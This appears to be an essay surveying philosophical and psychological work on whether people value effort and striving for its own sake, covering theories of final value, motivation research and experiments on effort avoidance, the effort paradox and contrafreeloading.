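# Do people value striving for its own sake, or for what it gets them?

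## What it means to value striving for its own sake

Striving is sustained effort towards a goal against resistance, whether or not the person reaches the goal. People often value it apart from its results. Someone who has climbed a mountain, paid off a house or learned the cello may say that the achievement would have meant less if it had simply been given to them. Philosophers ask whether striving is good in itself, while psychologists and economists ask why people value it and how much they will give up for it. For most of history, people who did not exert themselves risked hunger, so the love of effort may just be a habit that has outlasted the need for it. The dispute matters most for a post-scarcity society, in which goods are so plentiful that nobody has to work to get them, and for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a post-instrumental society, in which human effort, even at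 self-improvement, serves no practical purpose.

The philosopher Gwen Bradford, in *Achievement*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. Striving alone is therefore not enough, and climbers who turn back below the summit of Everest have striven to reach it without achieving it. Climbing to the top is an achievement, but landing there by helicopter is too easy to count. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm, though not for most people. Toiling at a plan one has hopelessly misunderstood does not count either, because the work is not competent. The product can be worthless. For example, being on top of a mountain has no value in itself.

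Base needs are food, shelter, safety, health and the other conditions of staying alive and secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* separates instrumental needs, such as an arsonist's need for a match, from categorical needs, the things human beings must have to avoid harm. Everyone counts food and water as categorical needs, but philosophers dispute what else belongs on the list. Pölzler observes that social scientists tend to treat "basic needs" as a technical term and define it to suit their purpose, though he prefers to start from ordinary usage. A narrow technical definition has a clear advantage for studying the value of striving. If a sense of competence or the respect of neighbours counted as a base need, the claim that people strive only to meet base needs would be nearly true by definition, and no evidence could test it.

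### Ends, means and sources of value

A thing has instrumental value when it leads to something else that people value, and final value when it is valuable for its own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a man who wants to give his sister penicillin because he wants to save her from pneumonia. If he learned that the drug would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it from her, but his wish to save her does not depend on any further result. English uses "want" for both attitudes, which makes them easy to confuse.

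Philosophers used to contrast instrumental value with intrinsic value. In *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), Christine Korsgaard objected that this runs two distinctions together. Final and instrumental value differ in whether something is an end or a means, while intrinsic and extrinsic value differ in whether its goodness is in itself or comes from another source. For example, people who want a mink coat would not swap it for a warmer plastic parka, so they do not want it merely as a means to warmth. But nobody would want coats if people did not mind the cold. The coat is an end for its owner, even though its value depends on things outside it. Korsgaard says that people value luxurious instruments "for their own sakes under the condition of their usefulness", a remark discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002). Someone might likewise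 value hard work for its own sake, but only on the condition that it is useful.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, defend the same possibility with the example of one of Princess Diana's dresses, which admirers value for its own sake because she owned it. They also count a thing's relations to its own parts among its internal properties. So if the product is part of an achievement, its worth can add to the achievement's intrinsic value, whereas any worth it gave to the effort alone would come from outside the effort.

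Korsgaard's scheme is flawed because her contrast between ends and means concerns how people value things, while her contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic concerns how things have value. Michael Pakaluk (2007), in *Distinguished Distinctions*, took this mismatch as a sign that something had gone wrong. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, repairs it by drawing both contrasts twice, once for the value things have and once for how people value them. Penicillin, for example, had instrumental value for millennia before anybody valued it. A man may treasure his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, valuing it neither for itself nor as a tool.

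Langton also thinks a thing can have several kinds of value at once. Digging a vegetable bed can feed a family and be worth doing for its own sake. Showing that striving is useful therefore doesn't rule out its having final value. A sceptic has to show that striving is valuable only because it is useful.

"Intrinsic" can also mean inborn. People who call striving "intrinsic to humans" may be making a claim about where the want comes from, not what it is for. An inborn taste for sugar may do a person little good, and many people come to love chess for itself though nobody is born loving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) reports near-universal agreement among philosophers that the everyday notion of innateness does not fit with biology and psychology. William James listed roughly forty human instincts in 1890,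 and later lists ranged from two to 110. In 1919 the psychologist Knight Dunlap complained of a writer who had posited an instinct of pugnacity and inferred that war would always be necessary. Anyone who argues from an inborn drive to strive to a permanent need for hardship makes the same mistake.

### Three questions

The claim that people value striving for its own sake conflates three questions: whether people want striving for itself, whether striving is good for them in itself, and whether they would live well if they never needed to strive.

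Psychology can study what people want, but its findings don't settle what is good for them. In Langton's examples, a miser foolishly values money for its own sake, and a child values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake even though it has no value at all. People can also fail to want what is good for them, as when young children refuse the food they need. Even if psychologists found that every human being longs to struggle, we still wouldn't know whether struggling does them any good.

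One can say that something is good for a person without calling it a good thing. If John is a villain, one may accept that his health is good for him but deny that it is a good thing, or even call it a bad one. Likewise, a burglar's patient mastery of locks might make the burglar's own life go better while everyone else has reason to regret it.

Whether people would live well without needing to strive is a question about their circumstances, and answering it does not settle the other two questions. A philosopher could consistently hold that striving has final value and that people would flourish without any need for it, because they would strive by choice, as people with private incomes do when they train for marathons. Another could deny that striving has final value but still think people would do badly without the need for it, because most of them would drift without a reason to get up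 in the morning.

### Four readings

Suppose a woman says that her house means more to her because she earned it. On two readings of her remark, striving is a means to something else. On the survival reading, people value striving only because it secures basic needs, and her remark expresses an attitude that made sense when a failed harvest could kill. On the psychological reading, people value striving because it brings pleasure, a sense of competence, structure, and status. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, will hold a view close to the psychological one.

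On the remaining two readings, striving is valuable for its own sake. The conditional reading limits this to cases where the goal is worth reaching or someone needs it to be reached, while the unconditional reading applies whatever the goal. Each of the four readings can be a claim about what people want or about what is good for them, and someone may accept a reading as one kind of claim but reject it as the other.

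*Games and the Good Life* (Ridge 2021) recounts a dispute between Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas that shows how the conditional and unconditional readings differ. Hurka thinks that overcoming difficulty is good in itself, even when the goal is as worthless as checkmate. Tasioulas replies with the case of Joe, whose main pursuit in life is counting blades of grass. Joe counts by hand for twelve hours a day, fasts every other day, and gets through ten times as many lawns in a year as an amateur could. This is an achievement on Hurka's account, but Tasioulas sees no value in it beyond some incidental reasoning. He concludes that overcoming difficulty has value only in an activity that is worthwhile in some other way. Neither view fits its reading exactly. Tasioulas lets play satisfy the condition, so overcoming difficulty can have value even in a game with a pointless goal. Hurka is willing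 to allow that a difficult evil, such as genocide, lacks the value of achievement, so his view is less extreme than the fully unconditional reading.

The conditional reading faces a logical difficulty. In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Miles Tucker argues that nothing can have final value in the way that Korsgaard's coat is supposed to. If the coat is valuable as an end, this is partly because it is useful, and it is useful because something else, such as warmth, is valuable. "Because" is transitive, so the coat is valuable because something else is. That makes its value derivative, and final value cannot be derivative. Tucker thinks that most such examples are really cases of sentimental value. By parallel reasoning, if hard work is valuable because the crop is valuable, its value is derivative too, and the conditional reading becomes a claim about means.

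A defender can reply with a distinction Ridge borrows from Jonathan Dancy, between what makes a thing good and an "enabling condition", which must hold before the thing can be good. A referee may have to be present for a football goal to count, but the referee doesn't score it. Similarly, the crop's worth might be a condition for the work to be good, while the work's difficulty and skill are what make it good. Tucker could reject this, since he counts anything that explains even part of a thing's value as part of what makes it good. His standard seems to admit too many kinds of explanation, but the defender still has to show that the effort itself contains some good for the crop's worth to enable.

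### The gardener

Suppose a gardener grows tomatoes for her household, digging, watering and fighting off slugs. To find out what she values in this, one can imagine changing her circumstances a step at a time and ask what she has lost. Yudkowsky recommends questions of the form "Would you do X if Y" for tracing where a value comes from, but warns that they easily mislead because people do not know their own values well. If the gardener recoils from a change, she may simply distrust it or be acting from habit.

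| Reading | Identical tomatoes arrive free and she stops growing | The satisfaction of growing arrives too, without the growing | She grows again, but nobody needs the crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Psychological | Pleasure, a sense of competence, structure, status | Nothing | Only the satisfaction of feeding people, if she used to feel it |
| Conditional | Work worth doing for its own sake | The same work, which the feelings do not replace | The condition that gave the work its final value |
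| Unconditional | Work worth doing for its own sake | The same work, which the feelings do not replace | Nothing |

When a delivery service leaves identical tomatoes on the gardener's doorstep, her household eats as well as before and her back stops aching. On the survival reading, this is pure gain, and if she misses the plot, she misses something that has already served its purpose. Bradford points to people who bake their own bread or brew their own beer when they could easily get better, and she takes leisure as a guide to what people think worth doing for its own sake. Such hobbies are evidence against the survival reading as an account of what these people want, but they are much weaker evidence against the psychological reading, because hobbies are also enjoyable.

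If a pill gave the gardener the pleasure, the sense of skill and the feeling of a day well spent, and her neighbours still thought as highly of her, but she still wanted to garden, she would seem to want something besides these goods. A defender of the psychological reading could reply that she wants another feeling, perhaps that of having really done it. Yudkowsky answers a similar argument, in which a philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son does so only for her own happiness. Told that mothers have died pushing their sons out of the path of a truck, the philosopher appeals instead to the importance the mother attached to her choice. Yudkowsky's answer is that a state of mind that causes an action need not be the action's aim. The mother was trying to save her son, and the gardener who takes pleasure in growing tomatoes may likewise be aiming to grow them. The psychological reading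 could still be right about her. It would even support the same way of life as its rivals if, outside thought experiments, she could get what gardening gives her only by gardening.

In the last step she has her plot again and works it as hard as ever. Her household and neighbours all have free tomatoes, one more would add nothing to anybody's life, and the whole crop goes on the compost. On the unconditional reading, she has lost nothing that gave the work its final value. On the conditional reading, she is uncomfortably close to Joe and his lawns, unless she is playing, which Tasioulas would treat as an exception. The case depends on the tomatoes being composted. If she were growing them to keep alive an old variety that would otherwise die out, the goal might still be worth reaching even though nobody needed the tomatoes, and her work would then have final value again on the conditional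 reading.

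## How a means to food and safety becomes an end

Suppose the gardener first dug her plot in a year when her family was short of food, and she still digs it now that they have plenty. She may have learned to love digging because it so often led to a good meal. Or she may have been born with a liking for this sort of activity, and would have had it even if her family had never gone hungry. The difference matters because if people have to learn the love of effort from its rewards, children who grow up without needing to make an effort might never acquire it.

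### Mill's miser and Allport's sailor

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argues that people at first want money only for what it will buy. But they associate it with getting what they want so often that having it starts to please them. Eventually some people want to own money more than they want to spend it, and this desire keeps growing even as their desire for the things it could buy fades. Mill thinks people come to love virtue for itself in a similar way. He considers this fortunate, because life would offer little happiness if people could enjoy only the things that satisfy their primitive desires.

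Mill also held that people want only happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore saw a "naked and glaring contradiction" between the claim that people desire only pleasure and Mill's admission that they desire money and virtue for themselves. Mill tried to avoid the contradiction by saying that money has become part of the miser's happiness. But a heap of coins can't be part of happiness as Mill defines it. He could reply that the miser wants the pleasure of knowing he has the coins. Mill does say that nobody would love virtue if being virtuous gave them no pleasure and lacking virtue gave them no pain. The psychological reading applies this view to striving. But one can accept Mill's account of how misers come to love money and still think that they then want money, not pleasure.

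The psychologist Gordon Allport built a general theory from such cases in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He argued against Sigmund Freud and William McDougall, who traced all adult motives to a few instincts. McDougall, for example, attributed people's enthusiasm for collecting bric-a-brac to the parental instinct. Allport replied that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, much as a tree stops depending on its seed. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may become a wealthy banker and long for the sea more than ever. A good workman can't bring himself to do a shoddy job, even when his high standards lose him money. Students who choose a course because it meets at a convenient hour sometimes devote their lives to the subject.

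Some of Allport's experimental evidence is weaker than these everyday examples. Rats that learned a habit while hungry often kept it up when full. Another researcher put collodion on rats' ears, which made them scratch, and a month later they still scratched more than other rats, although their ears showed no irritation. These experiments show that a habit can outlast the reason for it, but the rats may not have wanted to scratch the way the banker wants to go to sea.

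McDougall objected to the idea that practice turns a means into an end. If it did, people would most want to do their most practised activities for their own sake, but hardly anyone values getting dressed that way. Allport conceded the point and revised his theory to say that a skill is a motive in its own right only while a person is still mastering it. Learner drivers are eager to drive, for example, but once experienced they mostly drive to get somewhere. Scholars and craftsmen stay interested because they never finish learning. If Allport is right, people value striving for itself only while there is something left to master. But he also admitted that some people go on enjoying walks and talking for their own sake, and his revised theory doesn't explain why.

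Behaviourists, who explained behaviour by its outward causes and rewards, objected that old associations could explain these lasting interests. For instance, an angler might want to go fishing on a warm June day because he had fished in similar weather before. Allport answered that this explanation relies too much on chance, because people with a strong interest look for opportunities to pursue it.

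Allport's examples are good evidence against the survival reading as an account of what adults want, since the banker doesn't need to go to sea to feed himself. They aren't evidence against the psychological reading, since he may long for the sea because he enjoyed it.

### Drive reduction and its failure

If the psychologist Clark Hull was right, the survival reading is true of nearly everyone. According to *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019), Hull thought that all motivation began with four bodily needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. An unmet need produces tension, or "drive", and animals repeat whatever reduces it. Other things can become rewarding, as "secondary reinforcers", because they regularly accompany food or relief from pain. But they lose their power unless they are sometimes paired with the original reward. So if effort appeals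 to people only because it has brought them food, its appeal should gradually fade once they can get food without effort.

Animals did many things that Hull's theory couldn't easily explain. In 1930 Henry Nissen observed that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar maze. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that monkeys worked on complex puzzles without any reward, and he introduced the term "intrinsic motivation" for this. In 1953 Robert Butler showed that monkeys would learn to solve problems just for a chance to look around. Two years later, Montgomery gave rats a choice between exploring a maze and going back to their nest. Their bodily needs were already satisfied, and they preferred to explore.

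Hull's defenders tried to save the theory in three ways. Some suggested that new things make animals anxious, and that they explore to calm down. But the obvious way to deal with something frightening is to avoid it, and in experiments frightened animals generally explored less. Others suggested that animals had learned to like exploring because it led to food. But young animals explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn this, and Butler's monkeys kept exploring long after a learned link to food should have stopped motivating them. A third group added new drives, such as drives to explore or handle objects. This kept Hull's term but abandoned his theory, which held that drives come from bodily deficits, because exploring corrects no known deficit.

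Robert White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, proposed that animals and people have an inborn tendency to enjoy affecting their surroundings and getting better at it. He called this "effectance motivation" and saw it in curiosity and play. Robert Woodworth had suggested something similar in 1918, when he wrote of the pleasure of being a cause. Followers of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner could reply that when an animal seems to do something for its own sake, researchers haven't found the reward yet. That is always possible, which makes their view very hard to test.

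In White's theory, a curious infant explores for its own sake from the start, whereas Allport's sailor wanted a wage before he came to love the sea. Exploring may still be useful, because an animal that already knows its surroundings is better placed when food runs short. Natural selection could therefore favour animals that enjoy exploring, even though they don't explore to gain that advantage. Ryan and colleagues note that this idea is central to many modern theories.

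These experiments are much better evidence for an inborn interest in exploring and affecting things than for an inborn love of difficulty. Looking around takes little effort, and Nissen's rats may have crossed the grid despite the shocks, not because of them. Harlow's monkeys came closest to striving when they worked on puzzles, but they may have liked handling the parts without caring whether the puzzle was hard.

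### Learned industriousness

Hull thought that animals and people generally prefer less work to more when the reward is the same. *Cognitive effort investment* reports that many studies have confirmed this for both mental and physical work, although people differ in how much they avoid effort. The psychologist Robert Eisenberger explained how someone might still come to like effort. If a reward repeatedly follows hard work, the effort itself becomes a secondary reinforcer, so the person becomes more willing to work hard at other things. Eisenberger called this "learned industriousness". In early studies, rats and children rewarded for a hard task later persisted longer at another task than those rewarded for an easy one.

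This might only show that they expected to be rewarded for hard work again. Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, tried to rule that out. In a laboratory experiment with 121 people, they paid one group according to how much effort each person put into a memory task, which they measured from the heart and circulation. A control group's payments didn't depend on effort or performance. Everyone then chose how hard a set of maths problems to attempt, knowing that there would be no more rewards. The group that had been paid for effort chose harder problems. In online experiments with 1,457 people, paying for effort again made people more willing to take on demanding tasks.

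In *An experimental manipulation of the value of effort* (2024), Lin, Inzlicht and their colleagues also tested whether people can learn to value effort. *The pleasure of effort* (Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues, 2025) reports that a comparison of payment for effort with payment for performance produced results similar to Clay's but weaker.

Kraus and colleagues looked for signs that people enjoy effort, since someone can choose a harder problem without enjoying it. They trained 194 people on a memory task and paid 94 of them for effort. When people try harder, the heart takes less time to start pumping out blood after the electrical signal to beat. These 94 people earned one cent for every 0.2 milliseconds by which this interval shortened, though nobody told them what they were being paid for. The other 100 received matching amounts in random order. Everyone then did 40 unpaid addition problems,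 half easy and half hard, while electrodes recorded activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling.

After the hard sums, this muscle was about 12 percentage points more active in the group that had earned money for effort, measured relative to its activity just before each sum. After the easy sums, the difference was about 5 points, which was not statistically significant. The groups did not differ before or during the sums. So if the training produced any pleasure, it came from having made an effort, not from making it. Kraus and colleagues suggest this is because the money in training always came after the work.

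These results should be treated with caution because the two groups did not differ in how much they said they wanted to do the sums or liked doing them, and the statistical analysis provided strong evidence of no difference. The researchers also excluded 11 people from the effort group but only 3 from the control group, mostly because of equipment problems in the effort group, which may have left the groups less comparable than random assignment would have.

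Participants might also have smiled from relief that a hard sum was over. Kraus and colleagues reject this because smiling in the effort group went with liking the hard sums more. People who smiled more on average did give the hard sums higher ratings, but the corresponding effect from one sum to the next was not significant, so relief remains a possible explanation.

Training could also make people choose harder tasks because the tasks have become easier for them. Audiffren, André and Baumeister reviewed 63 meta-analyses in *Training Willpower* (2022) and concluded that training can improve performance on mentally demanding tasks. They propose that it may lower the cost of effort as well as raise its value. But Clay's control group also practised the memory task, so practice alone would not explain the difference between her groups.

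These short experiments show that rewards can shift people's choices soon afterwards, but not that people would go on seeking effort for years without any reward. Most people get far more of this training from daily life than from an experiment, since parents praise them for trying and employers pay them for working. In a post-scarcity society, effort would no longer bring food, but it might still bring praise, so the association between effort and reward could survive. However, Thomas Goschke, one of Clay's co-authors, suggested in a TU Dresden announcement (2022) that people may learn to avoid effort because others have mainly rewarded them for performance. If so, a society could make its members more or less fond of effort by choosing what to reward.

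### Competence as a basic need

Abraham Maslow's ranking of human needs is still widely taught. It starts with bodily needs, followed by safety, belonging, esteem and finally self-actualisation, which means developing one's full potential. Maslow thought that people generally turn to the higher needs once they have largely met the lower ones. On this view, people given free food would still strive, but for higher needs. But people don't always wait until their lower needs are met. Allport mentions Louis Pasteur, who for long periods was so absorbed in research that he forgot about food, sleep and his family.

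Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, does not arrange needs in a ladder. It holds that everyone has basic psychological needs for competence, autonomy (acting willingly) and relatedness (belonging with others), and that people do better when they meet these needs, whether or not they have plenty to eat. Deci and Ryan (2000) point out that Henry Murray, an earlier psychologist, thought people acquire most of their psychological needs. Self-determination theory instead follows White in treating the need for competence as inborn. Ryan and colleagues say that experiments have widely supported the theory, though two of them created it.

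If competence is a basic psychological need, it is harder to tell whether people strive for its own sake or to meet their basic needs, because they might be doing both. But competence is not a survival need like food or safety. Someone who has met all her survival needs and takes up the violin to feel competent is a counterexample to the view that people strive only to meet those needs, but she is what we would expect if people also strive to meet psychological needs.

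People can also need competence without aiming at it, just as someone who needs vitamin C may eat an orange because she likes oranges. A child may build a tower because she wants to see it stand, and become more competent without thinking about competence. So self-determination theory can explain why striving benefits people without implying that they strive for that benefit. It also doesn't imply that they need hardship, since children become competent through play too.

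Deci's early findings and those on learned industriousness could both be right, though they may seem to conflict. In the early 1970s Deci found that rewarding people for doing something interesting could make them less likely to choose to do it later. This happened when they felt the reward was a way of controlling them, but not when they took it as a sign that they were good at the task, as people can with praise. Clay and colleagues found that rewards made people more willing to take on hard problems. But a memory drill is dull, so people have little interest in it for payment to reduce. In Kraus's version, the participants also didn't know that the money depended on effort, so they had less reason to feel it was being used to control how hard they tried.

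### Does the origin of a motive undermine it?

Suppose natural selection made people fond of effort because their hard-working ancestors ate better, or parents taught their children to love effort so that the children could support themselves. A debunker may conclude that striving is valuable only for what it gets us, and that we will have no reason to love it once food is free.

How a motive began does not show what a person wants now. Allport calls the bond between an adult motive and its origin "historical, not functional". He gives the example of a woman who never wanted her baby and looks after it only because she fears the law and her neighbours' disapproval. Over time she comes to love the child. Years later, her son is a disgrace to her and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, but she stands by him. Her devotion began with fear, but it continues even though it now harms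 her reputation.

The history also doesn't show that striving is valuable only for what it brings. Tucker's argument that usefulness cannot give a thing final value is about what makes things valuable, while the debunker's story is about how people came to value striving. If parents taught their children to love music so that the children could earn a living as musicians, it would not follow that music is good only as a source of income.

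The debunker would do better to argue that the number of people who think striving is good in itself is poor evidence that it is. People would probably believe this whether or not it was true, because their ancestors did better if they believed it. Mill makes a similar point about habit. He notes that people sometimes keep doing things from habit when they no longer want to, and says that what comes from habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good".

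Allport's own examples support the debunker. He uses the same principle to explain the craftsman's high standards, the miser's hoarding and the stubbornness of phobias. One of his cases is a businessman who already has all the money he needs but works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry out his plans. If motives like these can become independent of their origins, the fact that the love of striving has done so is not evidence that striving is good.

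People also can't reliably tell whether they value effort for its own sake by learning where their love of it came from and seeing whether that love survives. Allport cites a writer, W. E. Leonard, who traced his phobia to a childhood fright from a locomotive and remained just as afraid. Someone might likewise learn that he works so hard because his father used to shame him for resting, wish that he could stop, and still feel guilty whenever he rests.

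The debunker can also doubt that the love of striving no longer depends on its rewards. The craftsman may not need the money anymore, but perhaps he still enjoys the respect of other craftsmen. If effort no longer brought food or respect, people might slowly lose their taste for it, as Hull's theory of secondary reinforcers would predict. White's theory predicts that they would keep at least an interest in doing things and getting better at them. Even if the taste for effort did disappear, that would not prove that striving had no final value, since people can lose their taste for something good.

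The argument about evidence has a limit too. Natural selection also explains why people enjoy food and hate pain, yet most debunkers don't conclude that pain is bad only because it is a sign of injury. A hedonist can reply that we know pain is bad from how it feels, without relying on an inherited belief. Someone who loves difficult work might say they can tell it is worthwhile from doing it, but the hedonist will answer that they are noticing the pleasure. To settle the disagreement, they would have to consider whether the work would still be worth doing without the pleasure, which they can't learn from how people came to love it.

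## What experiments show about effort and value

Someone who values hard work for its own sake should sometimes choose it even when an easier way leads to the same result. In many experiments that offer this choice, most people and animals take the easier way. But people also value things because they worked for them, and some seek out hard work they could easily avoid.

### Effort as a cost

Hull called the preference for the easier of two equally rewarding actions the "law of less work", and it applies to thinking too. In the demand selection task, which Kool and colleagues used in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010), people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards, one of which leads to harder problems. In *Do Humans Prefer Cognitive Effort Over Doing Nothing?* (2023), Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht gave 49 people a version of this task online. Both decks showed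 four digits, one at a time. People added 1 to each digit with the easy deck and 3 with the hard deck, so with the hard deck 1729 became 4052. They chose the hard deck 39% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

Otto and colleagues (2026) report that neuroscientists don't agree on why thinking feels effortful. One theory is that people can't give their full attention to two tasks at once, so working on one means missing what they could have gained from the other, and they feel this loss as effort.

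Choosing the easier of two tasks doesn't prove that the harder one feels bad. A commuter may take the shorter route without disliking walking. In *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024) therefore looked at feelings instead of choices, pooling 170 studies that covered 358 tasks and 4,670 people in 29 countries. All the studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that asks people how much effort a task took and how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt. When a task scored one point higher for effort, it scored about 0.85 points higher for these bad feelings (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). The link held for tasks that gave people feedback or some control, and for experienced professionals, whose mental effort had probably often paid off. It was somewhat weaker in Asia than in Europe and North America, but none of the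 other 14 factors they tested made a significant difference.

David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently unpleasant, and suggest that people may play chess "despite the effort, not because of it". *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* (2026), a reply in the same journal, objects that the question about effort really measures how difficult a task is, and that the pooled studies may not have included any thinking that people took up on their own initiative. Both objections seem right. People fail more often at difficult tasks, and failing is frustrating however hard they try. Someone testing equipment for a researcher also hasn't chosen the task in the way that someone doing a crossword has. And because David and colleagues compared group averages, their result doesn't show that a person who tries harder feels worse, as they acknowledge. They have good evidence that people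 find the demanding tasks researchers set them frustrating, but weaker evidence that effort itself is unpleasant.

### The effort paradox

*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) argues that treating effort only as something to avoid is incomplete. People and animals do avoid effort, but they also value things more after working for them, and mountaineers choose mountains partly because they are hard to climb. Effort can add value before, during or after the work. A runner may sign up for a marathon because it will be gruelling, a chess player may enjoy concentrating during the game, and a man may be fonder of a bookcase because he built it.

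Inzlicht and colleagues express the choice as a formula. In a simplified form it is:

net value = value of the outcome − cost of effort + value of effort

Suppose the tomatoes are worth 10 to the gardener, and the effort of growing them is a burden of 6 but is also worth 3 to her in itself. Growing them then has a net value of 10 − 6 + 3 = 7. Free tomatoes are worth 10, so she lets the delivery service bring them, even though she values the effort. So when people avoid effort, we learn only that its burden is greater than its value, not that it has no value. Her choices also don't reveal the two numbers separately, because growing tomatoes would still come to 7 if the effort were a burden of 3 and worth nothing to her.

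Now suppose she turns the free tomatoes down. Perhaps the effort is worth 8 to her, which makes growing them worth 10 − 6 + 8 = 12. Or perhaps the effort is worth nothing to her, but tomatoes she grew herself are worth 18, which also gives 18 − 6 = 12. An experimenter has to rule out the second explanation to find out whether people value effort itself. Even then, the value of effort includes any pleasure she takes in digging, so a positive value would be compatible with the psychological reading.

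In *Effort Paradox Redux*, Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders (2025) propose three possible solutions to the paradox. First, people may mistake their pleasure in a result for pleasure in the effort. Second, they may seek effort only because it brings them the most reward overall, which is consistent with the law of less work. In either case, effort itself could have no value, and a gardener who seems to love digging would really love what she gets from it. Third, effort may both attract and repel people, which is useful because it keeps them from doing too little or too much.

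### Valuing what one has worked for

Most of the evidence that effort adds value is about the value of the outcome. In *The effect of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1959), Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills invited women students to join a discussion group about sex. To get in, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter. Others read milder words or nothing. All of them then listened to the same discussion, which Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could. The women who had read the obscene words and explicit passages rated the discussion most highly.

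The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. Believing that one has suffered for something worthless is unpleasant, so the women may have persuaded themselves that the group was worth joining. Psychologists call this effort justification, although the women's test, reading aloud, was more embarrassing than strenuous. Inzlicht and colleagues note that the effect is weaker when people are well rewarded, presumably because the reward already explains why they went through the ordeal. The women were rating the discussion, so their ratings aren't evidence that they valued the test or would have wanted to take it again.

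Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely (2012) similarly found that people would pay more for storage boxes, origami and Lego sets they had made themselves. They called this the "IKEA effect", after the company whose customers assemble their own furniture. The effect disappeared when people failed to complete the object, or built it and then took it apart.

The builders seem to have valued having made something rather than the effort itself. If they had valued the effort, stopping just before the end should have made little difference, because they had already done most of the work. This fits Bradford's account of achievement, which requires a product, better than it fits the idea that people value striving whether or not they reach the goal.

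People may take pride in a product they worked hard on simply because they think the effort made it better. Jiga-Boy, Toma and Corneille studied PhD students waiting to hear whether a journal would publish their work. The students estimated how much effort they had put into the manuscript and how happy they would be if the journal accepted it. Those who reported more effort expected to be happier, and their belief that the work was better explained the link. They may well have been right, since careful work often is better. For them, effort was valuable as a means to a good paper.

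Animals show a similar pattern, and they are unlikely to be justifying their choices to themselves. Inzlicht and colleagues cite experiments in which rats valued the same food more after hard work than after easy work. Other researchers found similar results in pigeons, starlings and even locusts. One explanation is contrast, in which effort leaves an animal tired and hungry, so the food seems better by comparison. Similarly, someone who hated a long walk can still find that a sandwich tastes better after it.

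Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman, in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value* (2025), compared effort that people still had to make with effort they had already made. Their 91 participants repeatedly chose between money and a mug worth 15 Polish złoty, or about four dollars. Each mug was tied to a climb of 45 to 270 stairs. Some participants decided whether to climb the stairs for the mug or take the money. Others were told that they had already earned the mug by climbing and could keep it or give it up for money.

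Everyone made some of these choices about an imaginary mug and imaginary stairs. Some also made choices in a real version, after climbing 270 steps on a machine and seeing the actual mug. They knew that the experimenters would select one of their choices at random and give them what they had picked.

In the real version, people chose the mug less often the more stairs they would have to climb, but kept it more often the more stairs they had supposedly climbed already. This increase was small, and its confidence interval only just excluded zero. When the mug and stairs were imaginary, more past effort made people slightly less likely to keep the mug.

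Before people climb to get a mug, they must weigh the value of the mug and any enjoyment of the climb against the effort. Once they have climbed, the effort and enjoyment are in the past, so only the value of the mug is left to affect whether they keep it. If past effort makes people keener to keep the mug, this is evidence that they value the mug more, but it doesn't show whether they value climbing.

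The experiment also has a flaw. Everyone in the real version had climbed the same 270 stairs before learning about the mug, so people who heard that a mug had taken 45 stairs had worked as hard as those who heard 270. Participants may have assumed that a mug which takes more stairs to earn must be better, rather than justifying their own effort.

People also differed widely around these averages. Among participants who still had to climb, 41% found the mug steadily less attractive as the number of stairs increased, while 8% found it steadily more attractive. For the rest, its value rose and then fell, or fell and then rose. The 8% come closest to wanting effort, though they might have expected to be prouder of a mug that took more work.

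### Free food and boredom

Some experiments keep the outcome constant by offering the same reward with and without work. In 1963 Glen Jensen reported that many rats trained to press a bar for food kept pressing it when they could eat the same food from a dish. Many other species also work for food when they could have it for free, which researchers call contrafreeloading. Domestic cats are an exception and usually prefer the free food.

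Jensen's rats pressed the bar more if he had previously rewarded them for more presses, as learned industriousness would predict. But they may have pressed because a caged rat has little else to do, or to check that the bar still worked in case the dish ran out. In either case, they would get something from pressing besides the food, so pressing the bar and eating from the dish would not really have the same outcome.

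Boredom complicates experiments with people too. Suppose someone places no value on effort and is given a maths problem whose answer is useless. They would still do the problem if they found sitting idle more unpleasant than the effort. An experimenter who ignored the boredom might conclude that this person valued the effort.

In 12 studies, Wu and colleagues let participants choose between doing a mental task for about ten seconds and spending that time doing nothing. In some studies, doing nothing meant watching the computer do the task or looking at pictures without counting them.

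| Task | Alternative | How often people chose the task |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 to each digit | Doing nothing | 60% and 58% in two studies |
| Adding 1 to each digit | Doing nothing | 50%, 49% and 46% in three studies |
| Adding 1, 2, 3 or 4, at random | Doing nothing | 55% |
| Naming the colour of a word's letters | Doing nothing | 54% online, 40% in the laboratory |
| Naming the colour of a word's letters | Watching the computer do it | 63% and 67% in two studies |
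| Counting pictures | Looking at the same pictures | 59% and 51% in two studies |

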